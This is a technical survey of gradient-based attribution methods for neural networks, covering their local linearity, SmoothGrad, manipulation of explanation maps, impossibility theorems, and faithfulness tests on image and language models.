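In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, with random weights, the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A typical neuron's pre-activation crosses zero only a few times along the segment, and each crossing adds one boundary. N hidden units have 2^N possible on-off patterns, and with particular weights, a one-input network with only 3n + 4 neurons can produce a sawtooth with 2^n teeth. But Hanin and Rolnick found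 that adding a little noise to that sawtooth network's weights removes most of its linear pieces.

They also gave a formula for the distance from an input to the nearest boundary:

distance = min over neurons of |z| / ‖∇z‖

A neuron switches when its pre-activation z reaches zero, and z changes by at most about ‖∇z‖ per unit of distance. The more neurons a network has, the more likely it is that at least one is close to switching. In small networks with N neurons trained on handwritten digits, the average distance to the nearest switch stayed between roughly 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. The number of linear regions along a line through the origin and a training image stayed close to N. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero follows part of such a line, so its path can cross about N regions.

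*On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) proves that the maximum number of regions in a transformer grows exponentially with depth. Like the sawtooth example, this result depends on well-chosen weights, so it doesn't establish how many regions a trained transformer has.

A network with small linear regions can still be close to linear around an input, because neighbouring regions can have similar Jacobians. Zhang and Wu found that a region's gradient was closely related to the gradients of the regions around it.

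### Gradients that vary like noise

Gradients can lose this similarity as inputs get farther apart. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) computed the gradient of one-input networks with random weights at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

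The paper explains this by writing the gradient as a sum over paths from input to output, where a path contributes only if all its ReLUs are on. Suppose that in every layer, each input turns on half the neurons, and any two inputs turn on a quarter of the neurons in common. Half the neurons that are on for the first input are then also on for the second, so over L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. Different paths are uncorrelated when the weights are random, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L, or about 0.001 after ten layers.

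Skip connections slow this decay. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's pre-activations during training, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to make gradients less noisy.

But gradients fluctuate in trained networks too. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice. The classifier gave the correct class throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially.

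### Measuring the departure from linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure nonlinearity by the largest first-order Taylor error within a radius ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

The maximum is over every δ that changes each pixel by at most ε. Here ℓ is the training loss, although a class score would also work. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.9, the error is 0 when ε = 0.1. When ε = 0.3, the error is 0.2, because the tangent line gives 1.2 at x = 1.2 and the true output is 1.

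This error depends on the scale of the function, so a nearly flat network gets a low value even if its gradient poorly predicts the few changes that do occur. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) instead compare the actual change with the predicted one for image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other models can use. For a step of size η in direction u, the Jacobian J predicts an output change of ηJu. The departure scale is the smallest step at which the squared length of the actual change differs from that of the predicted change by more than about 10%, or the average cosine between the two changes falls below 0.9.

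They express the size of a step in gray levels, meaning the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. These are the medians over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using random directions:

| Encoder | Training | Departure scale, 10% tolerance | Departure scale, 50% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Labelled images | 0.12 | 0.40 |
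| ViT-S/16 | Labelled images | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | Images without labels | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 0.17 | 0.60 |

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changes a photograph by about 0.29 gray levels. For six of the seven encoders, the typical photograph's gradient is not accurate to within 10% over even that distance.

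The linear range is even shorter in the direction where the Jacobian predicts the largest change. After a step of about one gray level in that direction, the encoders' outputs had moved less than a fifth as far as predicted. In random directions, the outputs at first moved farther than predicted and fell short only after 4 to 20 gray levels.

These distances are much smaller than the steps that attribution methods take. With 50 steps from a black image, each step of Integrated Gradients covers a median of 2.6 gray levels, and the whole path covers about 130. Gradient × input extrapolates from a single gradient over that entire distance. Integrated Gradients can still give an accurate average if its samples are representative, but each sampled gradient may poorly predict the change over its own step. Steps of 0.15 gray levels would require almost 900 samples. This comparison is rough because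 the departure scales were measured at real photographs, not along the path from black.

Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested complete classifiers using DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that flips a prediction. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear and steps just past where the nearest class boundary would then be. If the classifier were linear, the first step would always flip the prediction. It did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, even though the median step was at most 0.13 gray levels.

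The gradient was still useful for predicting the direction of a change. ODIN, a method for detecting unfamiliar images, changes the image by 0.357 gray levels in a direction that should raise the classifier's confidence. The logarithm of the top probability moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount.

Training shortened the linear range. Before training, the median departure scale was 13.2 gray levels for ConvNeXt-T, 6.9 for ViT-S/16 and only 0.26 for ResNet-50. After training, all three were between 0.12 and 0.16. In a set of smaller ResNets, the departure scale was inversely proportional to depth before training and hardly depended on depth afterwards. These results would be unexpected if training made gradients less noisy, although Balduzzi and colleagues studied a different quantity.

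Results on language models are more favourable to the linear approximation, for at least one kind of change. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses the gradient to estimate how a model's output changes when a user swaps the worked examples in a prompt. The error stayed below 1% in models with up to 34 billion parameters. This figure is hard to compare with the image results, because an output that barely changes is easy to predict to within 1%. Exact linear reconstructions, such as those in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), do not show how close to linear a model is around an input, because each reconstruction is for that one input.

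### Robust training

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small, harmful changes by training it on images altered to increase its loss. Qin and colleagues found that γ depends on how thoroughly the training procedure searches for such changes. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with changes of up to 8 gray levels per pixel. γ was around 10 with one or two search steps and around 0.1 with four or more.

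A weak search for harmful changes to the input during adversarial training lets the network learn a loss surface so irregular that following the gradient no longer finds those changes, even though they still exist. Qin and colleagues therefore added γ to the training objective. On ImageNet, their network kept 47% accuracy under strong attacks of up to 4 gray levels per pixel, a record in 2019, and trained five times faster than with ordinary adversarial training.

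*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training reduced a similar linearity error about a hundredfold in a vision transformer. Szymkowiak and colleagues found much smaller gains. In ResNet-50 networks trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, the departure scale was between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, compared with 0.23 after ordinary training. Training against changes of up to 4 gray levels per pixel raised it from 0.23 to 0.38 for ResNet-50 and from 0.23 to 0.77 for a vision transformer. But with a limit of 8, ResNet-50's departure scale fell to 0.09.

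The results probably differ because one measure uses absolute error and the other uses relative error. Dividing a function by 100 also divides its Taylor error by 100, but it does not extend the distance over which the gradient is accurate in relative terms. In the ResNet-50 networks trained with the Euclidean limit, the predicted change became about 40 times smaller as the limit rose. These networks respond far less to small input changes, which makes them more robust and reduces the Taylor error, but a single gradient does not describe their response across a larger region any better.

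### SmoothGrad

A function can look smooth and still have an erratic gradient. Consider

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(100x)

The function f(x) = x + sin(100x)/100 never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + cos(100x), varies between 0 and 2. The average slope describes how f behaves over a distance of 1 better than the slope at a single point does.

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced for this reason, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

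SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_(k=1…n) ∇f(x + ξ_k)

Each ξ_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a network with several outputs, this averages the Jacobian over a neighbourhood of x. In the example, with σ = 0.1, the ripples cancel almost completely and the expected result is very close to 1.

Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad produced the clearest maps with about 50 noisy copies of the image and noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. For an image that uses the full range, that is 26 to 51 gray levels, more than 80 times the departure scale of any encoder in the table. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a different function, the network's average output over noisy copies, rather than giving a cleaner estimate of the network's own gradient at the photograph.

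SmoothGrad's average doesn't show how much the gradients differ. At (1, 1), the two-input network is on the boundary where its second unit switches. With a little noise, half the copies have the gradient (3, 6) and half have (−2, 11), so SmoothGrad returns (0.5, 8.5). The score for x_1 is small even though the output changes with x_1 on both sides of the boundary, with a slope of 3 on one side and −2 on the other. In the linear fit that Han and colleagues use to describe SmoothGrad, this difference between gradients is the loss that remains after fitting.

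Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye on a sample of 200 images and found them more coherent than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They conjectured that the method works because it averages out noise in the derivatives. The noise added to the input also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, which makes the map noisier. *AdaptGrad* (2024) tries to reduce this effect.

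### Changing the map without changing the prediction

In the ripple example, moving x from 0 to 0.031 changes the output by only 0.031 but reduces the slope from 2 to 0. Small changes to a photograph can also change a network's gradient sharply while barely affecting its output. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes that would alter an attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on 512 ImageNet photographs.

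Even with random changes of 8 gray levels per pixel, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for all three methods. Deliberate attacks were far more effective, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one photograph of a truck, an attack moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. They adjusted the image x′ to minimise

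‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and γ here is a constant that sets the balance between the two goals. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. In VGG-16, they could make a photograph of a dog produce the map of a cat, with a barely visible change to the photograph. The attack worked on all six methods they tried, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. No predicted class changed.

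Recent work extends these attacks. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on ImageNet. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) steers explanation maps for CLIP towards chosen targets while preserving the predictions.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that such results do not prove the methods wrong. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at each image, and that sensitivity differs between the two. This is a good defence of the plain gradient, but a weaker one of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, because users expect those methods to explain what produced the output. It's hard to see why two nearly identical images with the same output should need very different explanations.

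Curvature makes a network's gradient change from one input to another. In a smooth network, a small input change δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. The gradient stays the same only if Hδ is zero, which is always true in a linear model. Tiny changes can also add up across an image's many pixels. If a neuron has 150,528 equally weighted inputs and a weight vector of length 1, changing every input by ε can change its pre-activation by 388ε.

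Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit on how far a map can change while the output stays constant. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can turn the gradient a long way. Let n be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two points p and q on the surface, in a network whose nonlinearities are softplus curves,

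‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, q) ≤ βC·d(p, q)

Here d is the distance along the surface, λ_max is the largest curvature in the region, C depends on the weights, and β is the sharpness of the softplus curves. As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound disappears.

This suggests keeping the ReLU network for predictions but replacing its ReLUs with softplus, with β around 1, when computing the map. In the experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a single ReLU neuron with a suitable noise distribution. For deeper networks, they only observed that the maps look alike. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the input. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but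 with much less success.

However, the smoothed map explains the softplus network, not the ReLU network that made the prediction. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) avoids this mismatch by building the smoothness into the model that makes the predictions. It uses a shifted softplus that returns 0 at 0, learns β along with the weights, and penalises large values of β during training.

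## Tests of whether attributions predict model behaviour

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do with a different input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark in the X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a broad class of models, Integrated Gradients and SHAP scores are not a reliable way to answer such questions. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

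### The impossibility theorem

The theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user picks one feature of an input, a distance δ and two possible behaviours within that distance, such as "the output rises as the feature increases" and "the output falls". After seeing the scores, but not the model, the user chooses between the two, possibly with the help of a coin. Two numbers measure how well the user's rule works:

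- Specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" over all the models whose output rises.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" over all the models whose output falls.

Someone who tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 for both, and someone who always answers "rises" gets 1 and 0. For any rule that ignores the scores, specificity equals 1 − sensitivity, which Bilodeau and colleagues call random guessing. They prove that a rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do no better:

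specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

"Linear" here means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score the method would give that feature's function alone.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take values more than δ away on either side of its current value, and the baseline has some chance of lying outside that distance. A black baseline meets this condition for a mid-grey pixel and a small δ.
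- The class of possible models is rich enough to include any model that follows the behaviour in question within δ and is piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function, so large enough ones qualify.

This theorem applies to the neighbourhood the user asks about, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues guarantees only that a failure occurs in some neighbourhood.

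### Two models with the same score

The proof constructs pairs of models that get the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. We can do this with a single feature, a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and δ = 0.2:

A(x) = ReLU(x)

B(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8)

| | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

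Near the input, A's output rises and B's falls. But both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and x is the only feature, so completeness requires x to have a score of 1 in both models.

Suppose the user answers "falls" with probability p after seeing a score of 1. The user then answers correctly with probability 1 − p for A and p for B. Specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, which gives the inequality. We can add more features by giving each a separate function, and the linearity condition keeps the score of x the same.

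Attributions can also differ between models that behave identically near the input. For example, x gets a score of −2 in a model whose output starts at 3 at the baseline, falls to 0.8 at x = 0.8 and then matches A's output.

The plain gradient distinguishes A from B, because it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes, the gradient can separate without error the models that respond to a feature from those that barely do. How small the changes must be depends on the model. Their formal statement uses one δ for the whole class of models, so it holds only if there is a limit on how abruptly the models' slopes can change. Integrated Gradients and SHAP do not improve as δ shrinks, because their scores still depend on the output at the distant baseline.

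### Whether the theorem covers DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT is complete, but it does not satisfy the linearity condition for every network. It gave the equivalent networks f and g from earlier the scores (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1). A larger network that computes x_1 + f − g always outputs x_1, because f and g cancel. At the input (3, 1), the condition requires scores of 3 and 0, but DeepLIFT gives 2.5 and 0.5. The theorem as stated therefore does not apply to DeepLIFT.

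The proof still works because it needs only one suitable pair of networks. With the Rescale rule, the slopes of the two ReLUs in model B are 1 and 0.2, so x's score is 1.5 − 2.5·0.2 = 1, the same as in model A. If each additional feature has its own branch of the network, DeepLIFT assigns each branch's change to that feature alone. RevealCancel gives the same result. DeepLIFT therefore has the same worst case as Integrated Gradients, as long as the possible networks include this pair.

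### How often the answer is wrong

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average over a very simple class of models:

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

where n is at least 2 and a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, they compare the sign of the score with the sign of the slope. If the average of xⁿ over the baselines is between 1/2 and 1, the signs disagree for between a quarter and a half of the models.

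For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The score is then 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs disagree when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which is true of 31% of the models. The result also requires the baselines to average to zero, an assumption the proof uses but the published statement omits. With a single baseline of 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 0.2, and the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

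The researchers then tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit applications, chess endings, proteins and shellfish, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They asked two questions:

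- Does the output rise on average when the feature increases? A score above some threshold counted as "yes".
- Does the output vary more than it does for 80% of features? A large score, ignoring its sign, counted as "yes".

Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

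Part of the failure on the first question comes from how the test uses the scores. For a linear model with weight w, both SHAP and Integrated Gradients give w(x − x̄), where x̄ is the baseline value for Integrated Gradients and the average baseline value for SHAP. If x is below x̄, a positive weight produces a negative score, and the test gets the answer wrong even though the model is linear. Dividing the score by x − x̄ would avoid this.

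This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum, since x is rarely below the minimum. But Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing with the minimum baseline too, so the sign cannot explain the whole failure.

### Asking the model directly

Specificity and sensitivity are the lowest values over a whole class of models, so a single pair like A and B is enough to give poor values. The theorem therefore does not show that scores are useless for a particular trained network. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that its output never falls as income rises, can rule out such pairs.

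Anyone who can run the model can also use a simpler test, which is to change the input and run the model again, for example to see whether a 5% higher income would change a loan decision. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this approach for models whose output can change only at a limited rate. They test whether changing the values of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs on random combinations detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this is practical for a specific question about a few features but not for testing every pixel of a photograph.

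### Deletion, insertion and correlation tests

Researchers usually evaluate attributions by changing many features at once. Insertion tests add features in order of score, highest first, and deletion tests remove them in that order. Both use only the ranking of the scores. Correlation tests, like the one Ancona and colleagues ran for Sensitivity-n, take random groups of features and compare each group's total score with the effect of removing that group.

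The main flaw of all three is the one that led Sundararajan and colleagues to rely on axioms instead: the altered inputs may be unlike the training data. Suppose two features were always equal during training, and the model learned

f(x) = x_1 + 5(x_1 − x_2)

On the training data, the bracket is always zero, so changing the 5 to any other number would not affect the model's accuracy. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives scores of 6 and −5. Removing x_1 lowers the output by 6 and removing x_2 raises it by 5, as the scores predict. But both results depend on the 5, which has no effect on the output for any realistic input. A test like this can therefore reward a method for describing behaviour that never occurs in practice, and penalise one that describes the model well on realistic inputs.

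Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that removing a feature is a valid test only if the model learned during training to handle missing features. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to fill in hidden words. The marker for a hidden word is a familiar input to this model, so it can serve as the baseline. They add that gradients have a similar problem, because ordinary training does not push a model to be nearly linear over the changes people care about.

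A low test result also needs to be compared with other results. On a good test, random attribution scores should do badly, and scores from measuring each feature's effect directly should do well. If both get the same result, the test cannot distinguish good scores from bad ones. By this standard, Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on tabular data count against Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because the gradient sometimes did much better on the same questions. Their image experiments do not single out any method, since none did well.

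In deletion tests, removing the inputs with the largest attributions can change a model's prediction substantially. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained small networks to predict how many more flights a jet engine would last, using simulated sensor readings from NASA. They set the 20% of readings with the largest scores to their average values. In a recurrent network, this changed the prediction by 35.8 flights with Integrated Gradients scores and 35.3 with occlusion scores, averaged over 40 engines. In a separate transformer, using attention weights as the scores changed the prediction by 12.6 flights.

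On two harder sets of engines, occlusion did better than Integrated Gradients, by 60.8 to 41.5 on one and 51.6 to 35.1 on the other. The paper gives no result for removing 20% of the readings at random, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from choosing the right readings.

### Correlations near zero in image models

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers: the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers or hybrids of the two designs. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. For their correlation test, they removed 20 random groups of 224 input values from each photograph, each covering less than half a percent of the image.

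For Integrated Gradients, the average correlation ranged from −0.047 to 0.078 across the eight networks. No method did much better, so these low correlations alone aren't enough to conclude that its scores are uninformative about the model. The highest average for any method on any network was 0.085, and even occlusion, which measures effects directly, ranged from −0.024 to 0.050. A statistical test on the rankings of the 11 methods that ran on every network found no consistent differences between them (p = 0.57).

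The design of the test explains much of this:

- The researchers took the absolute value of every score before the test. If one pixel raises the output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both changes nothing, but their total score becomes 6 instead of 0.
- Removing so few scattered pixels probably has little effect on the output, which leaves mostly noise to predict.
- Twenty groups are too few to measure a weak correlation in a single photograph. Two unrelated quantities measured 20 times have a correlation that typically varies by about 0.23 around zero. Nishankar and colleagues found a spread of 0.22 to 0.25 between photographs.

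Averaging over 1,000 independent photographs should reduce that spread to about 0.007, so some of the averages are too large to be due to chance alone. But their signs change from one network to the next, so they are not evidence that any method is better. These results are evidence against this version of the test rather than against Integrated Gradients.

A second test in the benchmark removed pixels in order of attribution score and compared the scores with the changes in output. Results ranged from −0.056 to 0.213 for Integrated Gradients and from −0.045 to 0.234 for occlusion. The differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction (p = 0.055), a result the researchers call inconclusive.

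The highest-scoring pixel from Integrated Gradients fell inside a box around the object in at least 90% of photographs for four of the networks, including ResNet-50, but in only 62% to 66% for the other four, all transformers. A random pixel would fall inside the box about 60% of the time. This shows that results from a convolutional network may not carry over to transformers, but it is not evidence about what the networks relied on.

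### Equal results, different explanations

Methods can also do equally well on a deletion test and still give different explanations. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers one stop at a time, within limits such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi applied the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to six versions of the planner.

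For each decision, the test altered the data of the highest-scoring customer and checked whether the planner chose a different stop. With the gradient, the stop changed in 46% to 52% of decisions, depending on the version. The three methods' averages over all six versions were within 2 percentage points of each other.

But the methods gave the largest scores to different features. In the versions without a graph-based design, the gradient assigned about 60% of the total score to capacity and demand, while Integrated Gradients assigned over 40% to time windows and ranked them first. DeepLIFT gave the largest share to a group of features that includes the planner's record of the route so far.

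Afifi concludes that the three methods are equally faithful. The test alters whole customers, so it does not support this conclusion about the reasons the methods highlight for each customer. Two methods can get the same result by picking out the same customer, even if one does so because of the order size and the other because of the delivery time. Deciding between them would require changing order sizes and delivery times separately.

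In another experiment, the study similarly uses the gradient to estimate which small change, such as a later deadline or a smaller order, would alter the decision. It then runs the planner on up to three candidates to test whether the decision does change. This found a change that worked in 32% to 49% of decisions.

### Tests on language models

For language models, the amount of text that a test removes can matter more than which words it removes. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) examined an existing test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros. The test then measures how close the model's next-word predictions stay to its original predictions.

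On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, DeepLIFT kept 20 and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores contain no information about the model, but their result of 0.132 was better than DeepLIFT's 0.087 and Integrated Gradients' 0.089 because they left more of the review in place.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all the scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words on average. This preserves the ranking of the scores. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results into one number. In the "keep" version, high-scoring words tend to stay, so a good method preserves the predictions. In the "remove" version, those words tend to disappear, so a good method changes the predictions a lot. A higher number is better in both versions.

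The table gives averages over five datasets for three models, with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Value zeroing measures the effect of each word directly by setting its internal representation to zero.

| Method | Keep, smaller models | Keep, 70B model | Remove, smaller models | Remove, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.460 and 0.505 | 0.590 | 0.517 and 0.887 | 0.370 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.458 and 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.499 and 0.864 | 0.366 |
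| Value zeroing | 0.463 and 0.495 | 0.593 | 0.516 and 0.766 | 0.378 |
| Random scores | 0.365 and 0.427 | 0.510 | 0.499 and 0.779 | 0.377 |

In the keep test, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients beat random scores on all three models and roughly match value zeroing. The remove test is harder to interpret. On the largest model, both methods do slightly worse than random scores, but value zeroing does barely better than random there and worse than random on one of the smaller models. We can't learn much about DeepLIFT from a test on which measured effects do no better than random scores. Value zeroing is an imperfect standard, however, because it has the same weakness as other methods that ablate one input at a time.

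A more conventional insertion test, on the 8-billion-parameter model, separated the methods from random scores more clearly. The test added words in order of score, 5% at a time, and measured how often the model's answer still differed from its answer to the full text. Lower is better, and DeepLIFT scored 0.142, Integrated Gradients 0.153, value zeroing 0.150 and random scores 0.213. In the matching deletion test, where higher is better, DeepLIFT scored 0.266, Integrated Gradients 0.245, value zeroing 0.286 and random scores 0.231.

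These results show that the scores contain information about which words matter. In the corrected tests, however, Huang and Chan found that attribution methods beat random scores only when the share of words was above about half. They could not tell whether this is because the methods misorder the most important words or because the model needs much of the surrounding text to do the task. Their tests also still replace embeddings with zero vectors, which real text never produces.

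## Attention, normalisation and gating in transformers

The language models in these tests are transformers, which start from an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word) and update it layer by layer. Much of the calculation consists of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities, which DeepLIFT's rules cover. Those rules do not cover three other operations:

- Attention moves information between tokens. The layer computes a key and a value v_i for each token i, and a query for the token it is updating. The product of the query and the key gives a number z_i, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into positive weights p_i that add up to 1, and the output is Σ_i p_i v_i.
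- Normalisation divides a token's vector by a measure of the vector's own size.
- Gating multiplies two signals computed from the same vector, so that one controls how much of the other gets through.

### Products of two changing quantities

Attention and gating both multiply quantities that depend on the input. In the example from Ancona and colleagues, ReLU(x_1 − 1) · ReLU(x_2), DeepLIFT's scores at (3, 1) added up to 4, although the output rises by only 2 from the baseline (0, 0). To see why, call the two factors a and b, with baseline values ā and b̄ and changes Δa and Δb. DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative at the multiplication, which is b for the first factor and a for the second, so the scores add up to

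b·Δa + a·Δb = (ab − āb̄) + Δa·Δb

The expression in brackets is the true change in output. The extra term appears because each factor is credited as if the other had been at its final value throughout. Here Δa is 2 and Δb is 1, so the extra term is 2.

Integrated Gradients avoids this because it recomputes the gradient as both factors grow. DeepLIFT could also restore completeness by using the average of b and b̄ as the first factor's multiplier and the average of a and ā as the second's. Each input would then get a score of 1. But DeepLIFT would need a rule for the multiplication itself, because changing the slopes of individual neurons is not enough.

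Gradient × input has a similar problem in attention. Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 0 and values 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88. The values' scores add up to 0.88, but the query also receives 0.21 and the keys together receive another 0.21, which brings the total to 1.30. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traces the excess to the covariance between logits and values, which is counted once for the query and once for the keys.

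### A saturated softmax

If the first logit rises from 2 to 10, the first token's weight is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.5 when both logits are 0. The logit therefore accounts for a rise of 0.5 in the output. But the slope of the softmax is p(1 − p), about 0.00005 here, so gradient × input gives the logit a score of about 0.0005. As the attention weight on one token approaches 1, this method assigns less credit to the query and key that produced the weight.

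With two tokens, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits, and DeepLIFT's secant slope of 0.05 gives the correct score of 0.5. With more tokens, the softmax has several inputs that can change at once. An implementation then needs a separate rule for the softmax or has to break it into exponentials, a sum and a division, which brings back the problem of products.

### Division by the norm

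Scaling a vector by a positive factor scales its norm by the same factor, so the normalised vector does not change. Its derivative in the direction of the input is therefore zero, so the gradient × input attributions sum to zero.

The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The derivatives of the first output with respect to the two inputs are 0.128 and −0.096, so gradient × input gives the inputs scores of 0.384 and −0.384. These scores add up to 0, although the first output is 0.6.

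Normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues prove that, for LayerNorm, a common type, gradient × input keeps only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total attribution. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. The loss in a whole transformer is smaller, because skip connections also carry each vector around the normalisation layers.

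Integrated Gradients remains complete, but its individual scores can become very large. If we add ε = 10⁻⁶ under the square root in the example and use a baseline of (0, 0), the first output reaches 98% of its final value within the first thousandth of the path. After that, the gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance travelled. The exact scores are 3.75 and −3.15, for an output of 0.6. A program that samples 20 evenly spaced points misses the initial rise and returns about 1.38 and −1.38, which add up to almost 0.

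### Holding weights and norms constant

Ali and colleagues repair both operations by treating parts of them as constants during the backward pass. In attention, the weights p_i stay fixed at their forward-pass values, so Σ_i p_i v_i becomes linear in the value vectors v_i. In normalisation, the norm becomes a constant. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, because the scores' total now stays the same from layer to layer, apart from the effect of biases.

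The method also changes the Jacobian, keeping the derivatives through the values and deleting those through the queries, the keys and the norm. In PyTorch, a programmer only has to call `detach()` on the attention weights and the norm, then run gradient × input. In the normalisation example, the first output becomes x_1/5, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.

Ali and colleagues tested the change on transformers trained for several tasks. For text, they started from a sentence of blank tokens, restored the words in order of score, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Higher is better:

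| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| Constant norm | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

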